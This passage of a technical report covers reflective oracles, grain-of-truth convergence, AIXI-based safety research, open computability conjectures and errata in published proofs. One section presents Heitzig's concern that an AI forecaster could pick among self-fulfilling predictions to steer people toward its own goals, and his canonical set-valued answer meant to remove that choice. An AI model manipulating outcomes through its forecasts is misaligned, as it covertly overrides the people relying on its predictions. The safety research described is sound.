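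Evidential reasoning also requires a player to be uncertain about the program that both copies run. Two machines that make the same query get independent answers from the oracle, so once a player knows the program, its own action tells it nothing more about the other copy's action.

Changing the decision rule makes the Nash equilibrium theorem false, since mutual cooperation isn't an equilibrium of this game. The change doesn't affect the construction of a grain of truth, which is about forecasts. Evidential reasoners, including Wyeth's agent from the previous section, can use the same oracles.

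Meulemans and colleagues prove a different convergence theorem for such players. If their beliefs contain a grain of truth, the players converge, to within any ε, to what the paper calls a subjective embedded equilibrium. Each player's strategy is then nearly optimal by its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how its actions correlate with everyone else's. In the stronger embedded equilibrium, those correlations must be the true ones, and convergence to it requires further conditions. We can prove what follows from each decision rule, but we can't prove which one a rational player should use.

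### The prior

Wyeth and colleagues' convergence theorem for Bayesian players holds for any positive prior weights that a program can approximate from below, so nobody has to defend one particular prior. But this generality also means the theorem gives little information about any finite period.

The grim-trigger strategies show how much play can depend on the prior. The strategy gₖ cooperates for k rounds unless someone defects sooner, and defects ever after. If two players each give probability 0.999 to g₁₀₀₀ and spread the rest over the whole class, each wants to defect one round before it expects the other to, so both cooperate for 999 rounds. If they instead give 0.999 to g₀, both defect from the start. With the discount factor of 0.6 used earlier, the first pair gets a discounted total of about 5 each and the second gets 0. Both pairs have a grain of truth, and both end up defecting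 for ever. Replacing 1,000 with a larger number can make the cooperation last arbitrarily long, so no theorem that covers every positive prior can settle whether players cooperate in the first million rounds.

A simplicity prior seems less arbitrary. Meulemans and colleagues note that a Bayesian predictor's total loss is at most proportional to log(1/w), where w is the prior weight of the truth, so a simplicity prior leads to fast learning in simple worlds. However, simplicity depends on the programming language. Suppose the opponent in matching pennies never randomizes, and the shortest description of its strategy has 20 bits in one language and 1,000 in another. By the bound from the background section, a player who always bets on the likelier side makes at most about 20 mistakes with a prior based on the first language, and at most about 1,000 with a prior based on the second. With a discount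 factor of 0.9, the first 66 rounds carry 99.9% of the total weight, and the second bound doesn't rule out a mistake in every one of them.

Switching description languages changes every description length by at most a fixed number of bits, so the limit theorems still hold. A theorem about performance by a given date would need a specified prior, and researchers could reasonably disagree about which one to use.

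### Players with limited time

Fallenstein and colleagues accept that perfect Bayesian reasoners are unrealistic, but defend them as a first approximation that we can analyse. Studying them can also help show which features of real agents come from limited computing power and which come from being part of the world they reason about. Wyeth and colleagues add that a limit-computable oracle makes the assumptions "at least distantly plausible" for people. People should expect others to have roughly as much computing power as they do, and when they reason about one another's reasoning, they have to stop somewhere, which a reflective oracle is one way to model.

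The search for a limit-computable answer eventually settles on the right one, but it gives no time by which it will have done so. If two players search for the same oracle and stop at different times, their provisional answers may differ, which puts them back in the same position as Ann at the station and Bob in the park. The theorems hold for the idealised players but imply nothing about players with a deadline. This problem does not arise for the finite sets of queries that reduce to ordinary games, but nobody has extended the learning theorems to players restricted to such queries.

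Kosoy considered uncomputability the least serious problem with reflective oracles, since bounded versions probably exist. A harder question is whether the oracles help with anything except games. If they don't, either they are a poor model of reasoning about complex surroundings, or a realistic agent needs special machinery for dealing with other agents. In the second case, we could expect AI systems that surpass people at proving theorems and designing technology but fail badly at games, which Kosoy thought unlikely. Kusum's 2026 results partly answer the question, because they use a reflective oracle to learn rules about data from any source, with no other agents involved.

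### Models that leave some things open

Kosoy's proposal doesn't require the truth to be one of the hypotheses. It uses incomplete models, which restrict what may happen without giving every event a probability. For example, a model of two binary digits might require only that they differ. It allows 01, 10 and any random mixture of the two, without ranking them. Formally, an incomplete model is a convex set of probability distributions, while an ordinary hypothesis is a single distribution.

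A player can hold several incomplete models and give each a prior weight. To learn something about an opponent, the player needs only a model that the opponent's behaviour satisfies, such as "this player never defects first". The model can be much simpler than the opponent, so the player doesn't have to contain a full description of an opponent as complex as itself.

The player also needs a way to act when probabilities are missing, and Kosoy proposed minimax regret. The regret of a choice is how much worse it does than the best choice for the true distribution, and the player minimizes the largest regret the model allows. Suppose A pays 0.1 for certain, while B pays either 0 or 1 and the player has no probability for either. A rule that maximizes the worst possible payoff chooses A. If the player chooses B with probability b, the expected regret is 0.9(1 − b) if B pays 1, and 0.1b if it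 pays 0. The player minimizes the larger of these by setting b = 0.9, which makes both 0.09. So the player chooses B 90% of the time, and doesn't need an oracle to make two actions tie in order to randomize.

Under this rule, the plan that minimizes regret after seeing some evidence may differ from the plan that minimized it at the start, so Kosoy had the player fix a complete plan in advance. Kosoy hoped that players would converge to Nash equilibria under suitable assumptions but didn't prove it, and it wasn't clear how to make the players computationally feasible. If the approach succeeded, players with incomplete models could do well without meeting the central condition of the grain-of-truth theorems, though the theorems would still hold.

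### Answers that leave nothing to choose

Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, approaches equilibrium selection through forecasting. For example, a founder might ask an AI system how likely a startup is to succeed, knowing that investors will also read the answer. If the system announced 0.1, 0.8 or 0.9, the announcement would make that the actual probability of success. A system that picks one of these numbers is making a decision about the founder's future, and Heitzig worries that a capable system could learn to use this choice to pursue its own goals. Heitzig proposes a system that instead reports a set of probabilities determined by a fixed rule.

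For any set C that the system might announce, let f(C) be the probability of success once people have heard it. Heitzig requires

C = {f(C′) : C′ is a subset of C}.

C must contain exactly the probabilities that can result when people narrow the answer down to some part of C and act on that part. Let F(C) be the set of these probabilities. Any subset of C is also a subset of every larger set, so enlarging C never removes a number from F(C). By the Knaster–Tarski theorem, F therefore has a least fixed point, which is contained in all the others. The system reports this set. Kakutani's theorem guarantees that a fixed point exists but doesn't single one out.

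We can build up the answer from the empty set. In Heitzig's worked example, the probability of success is 0.40 if the system gives no answer, so the first set is {0.40}. Announcing 0.40 would lead to a probability of about 0.31, which we add to the set. Announcing 0.31 alone would lead to about 0.23, and announcing both numbers would lead to about 0.27, so we add these too. The set approaches the interval from 0.10 to about 0.26, plus some scattered points up to 0.40. This limit includes the self-fulfilling value 0.1 but not 0.8 or 0.9.

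The result is simpler if the system may report only intervals. The answer then runs from the probability of success with no announcement to the self-fulfilling value that people would reach by asking repeatedly. This holds if a higher announced number never lowers the probability of success, the probability changes continuously with that number, and announcing a range never leads to a result outside those its individual members would produce. With the same reactions to single numbers, the interval is from 0.1 to 0.4. Heitzig also describes a version restricted to a finite family of sets, which stops after a bounded number of steps. Announcing its answer reproduces that answer to within an error fixed in advance.

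The interval now depends heavily on the baseline, which is the probability with no announcement. If the baseline were 0.79, the interval would run from 0.1 to 0.79. At 0.81, it would run from 0.81 to 0.9. Heitzig defends leaving out the other self-fulfilling values on the grounds that someone who starts at the baseline won't reach them. An alternative rule includes every self-fulfilling value and gives an interval from 0.1 to 0.9 in the worked example. Either rule leaves the system nothing to select, but the designer must choose between them, which Heitzig acknowledges is a real modelling decision.

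Heitzig's theorems are about forecasts that people act on, and don't replace the results about programs that play best responses. Someone who receives a set of probabilities needs a rule for acting on it, such as Kosoy's minimax regret. For safety checks, Heitzig suggests a cautious rule in which a system compares the highest probability of harm in the set with a threshold.

### Are such idealised agents worth studying?

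AIXI Labs, an AI safety organisation announced in 2026 whose founders include Wyeth, is built on the view that they are. The founders argue that methods with clean mathematics usually apply only to narrow settings, while the methods behind the most capable systems are hard to analyse. AIXI is both general and open to analysis. The founders would prefer to study efficient algorithms with guarantees in equally general environments, but think that requiring efficiency in the worst case rules out too much. Textbook reinforcement learning often assumes that an agent can recover from any mistake, which excludes the catastrophic traps that matter most for safety.

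The founders also believe that AI agents trained by reinforcement learning over long periods come to resemble some version of AIXI as they grow more powerful. They say this claim needs to be made more rigorous and list open questions about it, including how to model agents that reason about themselves while improving. Wyeth provisionally takes the more modest position that AIXI is the simplest model rich enough to include the problems of aligning a superintelligence.

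A commenter on the announcement argued that someone could plausibly define a series of agents that approaches AIXI, but that this gives little reason to think current training methods produce one. AIXI takes its reward as given and maximizes it, whereas developers use reward as a signal to produce the behaviour they want, and choose training methods partly because the signal works. On this view, a better starting point is an assistance game, in which a machine has to work out what a person wants.

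Another commenter asked whether a working version of AIXI would be dangerous. Replies defending the project said the aim is to develop safety arguments for theoretical variants and adapt them to language models, not to train language models to be more like AIXI. A separate comment described language models as the best known approximation to AIXI, and the project as an attempt at a theory of what they do.

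The objection about reward applies to the equilibrium theorems, which assume that each player maximizes a reward it can observe. If advanced AI systems turn out not to work that way, the theorems will still be true but won't describe those systems. Kusum's error bounds and the dominance of the mixture ζ are unaffected, because they are about prediction and don't involve reward.

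## Which open conjectures are ready for a proof system

Some open questions are about reflective oracles as already defined and need only a proof, but a proof can't settle a disputed modelling choice. The table applies the background section's three conditions to the main open questions: every term is defined, the answer doesn't depend on a disputed choice, and a proof would settle what researchers wanted to know.

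| Question | Terms defined? | Free of disputed choices? | Would a proof settle it? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a measure that every reflective oracle can compute but ordinary programs can't estimate? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Ready; the answer is no |
| How weak can a reflective oracle be? | Once we choose a measure of strength | Yes | Yes | Ready; answered below |
| Can a program compute every hypothesis in the reflective class from Kusum's standard predictor? | Yes | If stated for every oracle and programming language | Yes | Ready |
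| Does the class contain a dominant predictor for which this is impossible? | Yes | If stated for every oracle | Yes | Ready |
| Does normalised Solomonoff induction learn random rules that cover only some digits? | Yes | If stated for every programming language | Yes | Ready |
| Can Thompson sampling use a simplicity prior? | Only partly | Yes | Yes | Partly answered below |
| Is every limit-computable solution of the grain-of-truth problem equivalent to one with a reflective oracle? | No | No | Not yet | Needs a definition |
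| Do players who explore gently reach proper equilibria? | No | No | Not yet | Needs a definition |
| Can ℙ be certain of a useful version of its own reflection principle? | No | No | Not yet | Needs a definition |
| Which equilibrium, decision rule or principle of self-trust is right? | No | No | No | Not a proof target |

Wyeth and colleagues raised the first two questions in 2025, and nobody seems to have published an answer to either. The answers below are this report's own, and no one has yet checked them by machine. They rely on theorems that Carl Jockusch and Robert Soare published in 1972.

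### Reflective oracles form an effectively closed set

A reflective oracle has an answer probability for each query and a cutoff for each machine and input. We can write all these numbers in binary and interleave their digits into one infinite sequence, which we'll call a name of the oracle. Some numbers have two binary expansions, so an oracle can have many names.

Most binary sequences are not names of reflective oracles, and a program that reads such a sequence can always discover this after finitely many digits. To see why, take a machine T with cutoff q on some input. The definition makes these requirements:

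- for every k, the probability that T prints 1 within k steps is at most q, and the probability that it prints 0 within k steps is at most 1 − q;
- at every threshold below q, the oracle answers 1 with probability 1;
- at every threshold above q, it answers 1 with probability 0.

T can make only finitely many queries and coin flips in k steps, so its probability of printing 1 by then is a finite sum of products of answer probabilities, which a program can calculate to any accuracy. If this probability exceeds q, the program will detect that after calculating enough digits. It can detect failures of the other requirements in the same way, because each failure is also a strict inequality, such as an answer probability less than 1 at a threshold below q. With more than two output symbols, the cutoffs must also sum to one, and the program will eventually detect any difference from one.

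A set with this property is effectively closed. The space of all binary sequences is compact, and the 2015 existence theorem of Fallenstein and colleagues guarantees that the set of names isn't empty, so Jockusch and Soare's basis theorems apply. Each states that a non-empty, effectively closed set of binary sequences has a member that is weak in some particular sense.

Wyeth and colleagues' search for a limit-computable oracle has the same structure. It tests finite pieces of an oracle, each in finite time, and any infinite chain of pieces that pass the test converges to a reflective oracle.

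### No extra measure is common to all reflective oracles

Machines with any reflective oracle can compute every estimable measure. To show that no other measure is computable with every reflective oracle, we take a measure ν that isn't estimable and find a reflective oracle with which no machine can compute ν.

For any uncomputable set A of whole numbers, some member of the closed set does not compute A, by one of the basis theorems. We can't apply this theorem directly to measures, because a measure consists of real numbers, and different oracles might compute different approximations to the same number, but we can adapt the proof.

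If machines with oracle O could compute ν, then ν would be the completion of one of them. Every name of O contains that machine's cutoffs, so an ordinary program could read the name and print ν(x) to within 1/k, for any string x and any k. To prove that machines with oracle O cannot compute ν, it is therefore enough to find a name of O from which no program can do this.

We start with the set of all names and consider the programs one at a time, shrinking the set at each step. Suppose Q is the set that remains and e is the next program.

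1. If e ever prints a value that is wrong by more than 1/k when it reads some member of Q, it does so after finitely many digits. We keep only the members of Q that begin with those digits.
2. Otherwise, if there is a member of Q and a pair (x, k) for which e never answers, we keep only the members from which e never answers for that pair. This smaller set is effectively closed because any answer would appear after finitely many digits.

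One of these two cases must apply. If neither did, e would give correct answers from every member of Q, and we could estimate ν without an oracle, contrary to our assumption. To do so, we would run e on longer and longer finite beginnings of sequences, discarding those found to have no continuation in Q. We would stop once every remaining beginning gives an answer and all the answers lie within 2/k of one another. By compactness, there is some length at which e answers from every beginning that has a continuation in Q. When we stop, at least one remaining beginning has a continuation in Q, so its answer is within 1/k of ν(x), and every other answer is within 3/k of ν(x).

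The sets we keep are closed and non-empty, and each contains the next, so by compactness some name belongs to all of them. No program can compute ν from that name. Therefore, every reflective oracle can compute a measure if and only if the measure is estimable.

The same construction can avoid every measure on a list by handling each pair of a program and a measure in turn. For any reflective oracle, we can list the non-estimable measures it computes and find a second reflective oracle that computes none of them. In the earlier example of players with unrelated oracles, Ann and Bob might therefore share only the strategies that ordinary programs can estimate.

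### How weak a reflective oracle can be

No set of whole numbers has the same computing power as a reflective oracle, so logicians can't measure the oracle's strength in the usual way, by finding such a set. Suppose machines with the oracle could decide membership in a set A, and a program using A could estimate all the oracle's answer probabilities. A machine with the oracle could then estimate, without randomness, the oracle's answer about that machine and do the opposite, which contradicts the oracle being reflective. To measure strength, we can instead ask how powerful a device has to be to print a name of some reflective oracle.

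The device must be able to complete Peano arithmetic, which means deciding every sentence of arithmetic one way or the other without contradicting the axioms. Logicians say that a device with at least this much power has a PA degree.

The device needs this much power because it can guess the output of ordinary programs that print 0 or 1 if they stop. Given a name, it can look up the answer probability for such a program at threshold 1/2, estimate it to within 1/4, and guess 1 if the estimate is above 1/2 and 0 otherwise. If the program stops, the probability is 0 or 1, so the guess is right. If it doesn't stop, any guess is acceptable. Abou Samra and Madore (2026), in *An order-reversing embedding of Turing degrees into Arthur–Nimue–Merlin degrees*, describe an oracle that makes guesses of this kind, with an adversary choosing the answer whenever the program runs forever. They note that the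 ordinary oracles powerful enough to replace it are exactly those with a PA degree.

A PA degree, which is enough to guess the outputs of ordinary programs, is also enough to compute a name of a reflective oracle, which answers questions about machines that use that same oracle. The names of reflective oracles form a non-empty effectively closed set, and a PA degree is exactly the power needed to compute a member of any such set, as *Bad oracles in higher computability and randomness* (2019) explains.

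The 2013 reflection principle also requires a PA degree. The coherent assignments ℙ that satisfy it form an effectively closed set, because any violation of coherence or of the principle shows up in finitely many digits of ℙ's values. A PA degree can therefore compute one of these assignments. Conversely, a program that can read ℙ's values can complete arithmetic. It goes through the sentences one at a time and adds either the sentence or its negation, whichever it first finds to have positive probability together with everything added so far.

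Leike and colleagues proved that some reflective oracle is limit-computable. The low basis theorem strengthens this by showing that some reflective oracle has a low name, meaning that the halting problem for programs that can read the name is no harder than the ordinary halting problem. *Limit complexities revisited* (2008) gives a short proof of the theorem. We go through the programs that can read a name one at a time. If a program would run forever on some of the remaining names, we keep only those names. Otherwise, the program stops on every remaining name, and we keep them all. A halting oracle can determine which case applies at each step, so it can also determine which programs stop on the final name.

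Unlike some other limit-computable sets, a low set can't be as powerful as a halting oracle. If a program reading a low name can approximate a number in the limit, an ordinary program can too.

No reflective oracle belongs to a lower level in the background section's table of computability. Suppose a program could approximate all the answer probabilities from below. It could then approximate the cutoffs from below too, because a cutoff is above r exactly when the oracle sometimes answers 1 at a threshold above r. For any machine with cutoff q, a second machine can draw a digit from the first machine's completion and print the opposite digit, so its cutoff is 1 − q. A lower bound on 1 − q gives an upper bound on q, so the program could estimate every cutoff. A machine could then predict its own output and print the opposite, which is a contradiction.

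There is also no weakest name. A weakest name would be computable from every other name, but the basis theorem for sets rules this out for any uncomputable set. Some kinds of weakness also can't be combined in one name. The hyperimmune-free basis theorem, covered in Simpson's course notes (2009), gives a name such that every function computed by a program reading it is bounded everywhere by some computable function. Such a name can't be limit-computable, because every uncomputable, limit-computable set lets some program compute a function that no computable function bounds everywhere.

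To make an oracle computable, we have to limit which machines it answers questions about. *Resource-Limited Reflective Oracles* describes a version that covers only machines with sufficiently short running times. The post suggests that this version could lead to a reflective form of AIXItl, a variant of AIXI with limited time and program length, but doesn't construct one.

### A consequence for Thompson sampling

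The convergence theorem for Thompson sampling doesn't cover the usual simplicity weights, because they sum to less than one. The existence of low oracles rules out one way of fixing the weights.

Suppose a prior on machine numbers sums to one, a program reading the oracle's name can estimate the prior, and each number k has weight at least c · 2^(−K(k)) for some fixed c > 0. Then we can use the prior to solve the halting problem. If a program of n bits stops after t steps, it describes t, so 2^(−K(t)) is at least a positive bound bₙ computable from n. We add up the prior weights of successive numbers until the total exceeds 1 − c · bₙ. The numbers counted must include t, because otherwise adding its weight would bring the total above one. So if the program hasn't stopped after as many steps as the largest number counted, it never will.

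With a low oracle, no program can solve the halting problem from the oracle's name, so no such prior exists. A repair may still be possible, because many machines generate the same environment and a player may need only their combined weight to be large. It is still open whether some prior achieves that for every environment.

### Three questions that still need a proof

Kusum left open two questions about computing every hypothesis in the reflective class from a single predictor's forecasts. The first is whether a program can do this from the standard predictor's forecasts. The second is whether the class has some dominant member whose forecasts aren't enough for any program to do it. At least one answer must be yes, because the standard predictor is itself a dominant member.

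The question about the standard predictor needs more care, because the predictor depends on the oracle and on the programming language that defines simplicity. The oracle determines how lost probability is divided, so the answer might differ between oracles. A precise version would be whether, for every reflective oracle and every language, every hypothesis is computable from the predictor's forecasts.

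The question about dominant members is a better target because it doesn't refer to a particular predictor. We could ask whether, for every reflective oracle, the class contains a dominant predictor ρ and a hypothesis ν such that no program computes ν from ρ's forecasts. Kusum's methods make it easy to add information to a predictor by storing it in the forecasts after histories that hardly matter. To find a suitable ρ, we would instead need to remove information from the forecasts while keeping ρ dominant.

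The third question dates from 2011, when, as Kusum reports, Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane asked whether normalised Solomonoff induction can learn computable random rules that apply only to some digits. The earlier example of digits copied with probability 0.9 is one such rule. A proof would have to cover every programming language and every computable rule of this kind, while a counterexample would need only one language and one process.

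A proof for the ordinary predictor needs a different method from the one Kusum used for the reflective predictor, because Kusum's proof relies on a comparison hypothesis that may lie outside the ordinary predictor's class.

### When easy answers show that a definition is wrong

Wyeth and colleagues want to know how central reflective oracles are among solutions to the grain-of-truth problem. One more specific question is whether every limit-computable solution is equivalent to one that uses a reflective oracle. We can exclude small classes, such as the grim triggers, by requiring a solution to contain every strategy that an ordinary program can estimate, but defining "equivalent" is harder.

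Let 𝒫 be the class of strategies for some limit-computable reflective oracle, and let ζ be its dominant mixture. We can adapt one of Kusum's constructions to define a strategy π₀ whose action probabilities encode the solution to the halting problem, and which assigns every sequence of actions a probability within a factor of two of the one ζ assigns. If we add π₀ to 𝒫, ζ still dominates every strategy in the larger class, and the class still contains best responses to ζ, so the larger class is also a limit-computable solution. We can use it to quickly answer three possible versions of the question.

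- **Is every solution identical to some reflective oracle's class?** No. The enlarged class contains π₀ but not the strategy that swaps π₀'s two actions. A reflective oracle's class always contains both or neither.
- **Is every solution contained in some reflective oracle's class?** Yes, but this is true of any countable class of strategies. We can choose an oracle that completes a machine that never prints anything in such a way that its output describes all the strategies in the class.
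- **Is every solution contained in the class of some limit-computable reflective oracle?** No. Machines with that oracle could solve the halting problem by comparing π₀ with ζ, and no limit-computable reflective oracle makes this possible.

None of these answers settles whether the problem has a fundamentally different solution. A better definition might require a solution to contain every strategy that a program can compute from its members. This would rule out the enlarged class, because a program could use π₀ and ζ to produce strategies that ζ doesn't dominate. We would still have to decide whether such a program can read a strategy's probabilities or only draw actions from it.

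The reflective universal inductor of Meulemans and colleagues would be a good test of any proposed definition. A definition would be too weak if it made the inductor equivalent to a reflective oracle just because we can encode any countable class in an oracle.

The question about gentler exploration also needs definitions. The question about ℙ's view of its own accuracy depends on which versions of the principle would be useful to an agent.

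For equilibria, decision rules and self-trust, a definition is missing, and researchers also disagree about which outcomes a rational agent should want. We can still prove that a certain rule leads to a certain outcome, and such conditional statements can be good proof targets.

### Errors that close reading has found

Later readers found errors or gaps in several published results. The most important of these results was the 2016 claim by Leike and colleagues about Kalai and Lehrer's version of the grain-of-truth problem. They gave no detailed proof. Wyeth and colleagues did not give one until 2025, and it was for a weaker conclusion.

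The 2025 paper also needed a correction, to the proof of its Theorem 45. Under that theorem, if a program can approximate next-symbol probabilities from below, then some ordinary probabilistic machine produces symbols with those probabilities. The proof assumes that the approximating program has access to the oracle, so the machine it constructs would need the oracle too, and the proof as written establishes a different theorem. A published erratum removes the reference to the oracle, and the rest of the argument works unchanged.

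The proof that the search for a limit-computable oracle succeeds contains another slip. The paper says that an oracle's kth partial approximation differs from the final oracle by at most 2⁻ᵏ⁻¹, but its rules guarantee only 2⁻ᵏ. For example, they allow an answer probability to go from 1/2 to 1/4, then to 1/8, and so on towards zero. The approximation at k = 1 is then 1/2 away from the limit, while the stated bound is 1/4. The theorem is still correct because the next step of the proof requires only the 2⁻ᵏ bound. The paper also states that the search has exactly two possible starting points, although its definition allows the values 0, 1/2 and 1 for each output symbol. This doesn't affect the proof, which requires only that the number of starting points be finite.

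Another proof left out a condition. In the 2015 post *Multibit reflective oracles*, Fallenstein checked that the graph was closed and then applied the infinite-dimensional Kakutani theorem. Wyeth pointed out in a comment that a closed graph can replace the theorem's original condition only if the space is metrizable, meaning that some notion of distance describes which sequences converge. The space is metrizable because it has only countably many coordinates, and the 2025 paper includes the missing step.

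Self-AIXI predicts its later actions with a mixture of strategies, so it should update the weights in that mixture after each action. According to Wyeth and colleagues, the formula for the agent's expected reward in the 2023 Self-AIXI paper mistakenly leaves out the update for the latest action.

Suppose the agent gives equal weight to always going left and always going right, and it will get a reward of 1 next round if it repeats its current action. After going left, it should be certain that it will go left again, so it should expect a reward of 1. Without the update, it expects only 1/2. Wyeth and colleagues think the definition probably wasn't meant to omit the update, because the omission conflicts with the rest of the paper. Omitting it would also make the agent use causal instead of evidential decision theory for its next step.

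A proof checker would have rejected the unsupported steps in these proofs, but it can't always catch a mistake like the one in the Self-AIXI paper. If researchers entered the wrong formula as the agent's definition, the checker could accept valid proofs about an agent they didn't mean to describe. Someone would still have to compare the formal definitions with the intended ones, for instance by working through small cases like the one above.

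### What a formal proof would need

No one seems to have published a machine-checked proof of the 2013 reflection theorem or of the existence of reflective oracles. Formalising the main results about reflective oracles would require four pieces of mathematics.

- **Oracle machines.** The definition has to cover programs that flip coins and receive random answers, and to give the probability of each output within k steps. It also needs a numbering of machines, so that queries can refer to them.
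- **The recursion theorem.** This gives machines access to their own code. The constructions of equilibrium strategies and of the dominant mixture ζ both use it. Lean, a widely used proof assistant, has a version for deterministic programs in its main library.
- **A fixed-point theorem.** The published existence proofs use the version of Kakutani's theorem for infinitely many coordinates that Glicksberg and Fan proved.
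- **Semimeasures.** The results about learning need semimeasures, their completions and dominance. Those about convergence also need the theorem of Blackwell and Dubins.

We can avoid the infinite-dimensional fixed-point theorem. In the 2015 existence proof, each answer and each evaluation has its own condition, which involves only finitely many unknowns. For any finite list of conditions, we can hold all the other unknowns constant and apply the ordinary Kakutani theorem to find values that satisfy the whole list. Each condition defines a closed set in a compact space, so by compactness some choice of values satisfies all the conditions at once. This route also avoids the question of metrizability.

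The answers to the first two questions in the table would make good early formalization projects. They need oracle machines, the existence theorem and compactness, but not the theory of learning. The basis theorems have short proofs. Kusum's open questions require more preparation, including a formal theory of program length.

In 2015, Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar implemented a non-probabilistic form of reflection in the proof assistant HOL4. Their principle allows a user to conclude φ from a proof that φ is provable. By Löb's theorem, a consistent system can't prove this principle for every sentence from its own axioms, so they assumed the existence of a large cardinal, an infinite set so large that the usual axioms of set theory can't prove it exists. They used this assumption to construct a model of HOL's logic inside HOL. They also extended the method to systems that replace themselves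 with successors, but this required an infinite hierarchy of such assumptions, similar to the hierarchies that the probabilistic approach was meant to avoid.

By late 2026, AI systems could find proofs of well-known conjectures and have a proof assistant check every step. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reported in a newsletter that the startup Physical Superintelligence had used a system running an unreleased Anthropic model to prove a conjecture that Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis posed in 2008, about when quantum computers can be exponentially faster than ordinary ones. The system had a complete proof on the third day and later improved the result twice. The proof assistant Lean accepted both the first proof and the final version. For the questions marked as ready in the table, the harder part may now be writing the definitions in Lean and making sure they match what researchers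 mean.
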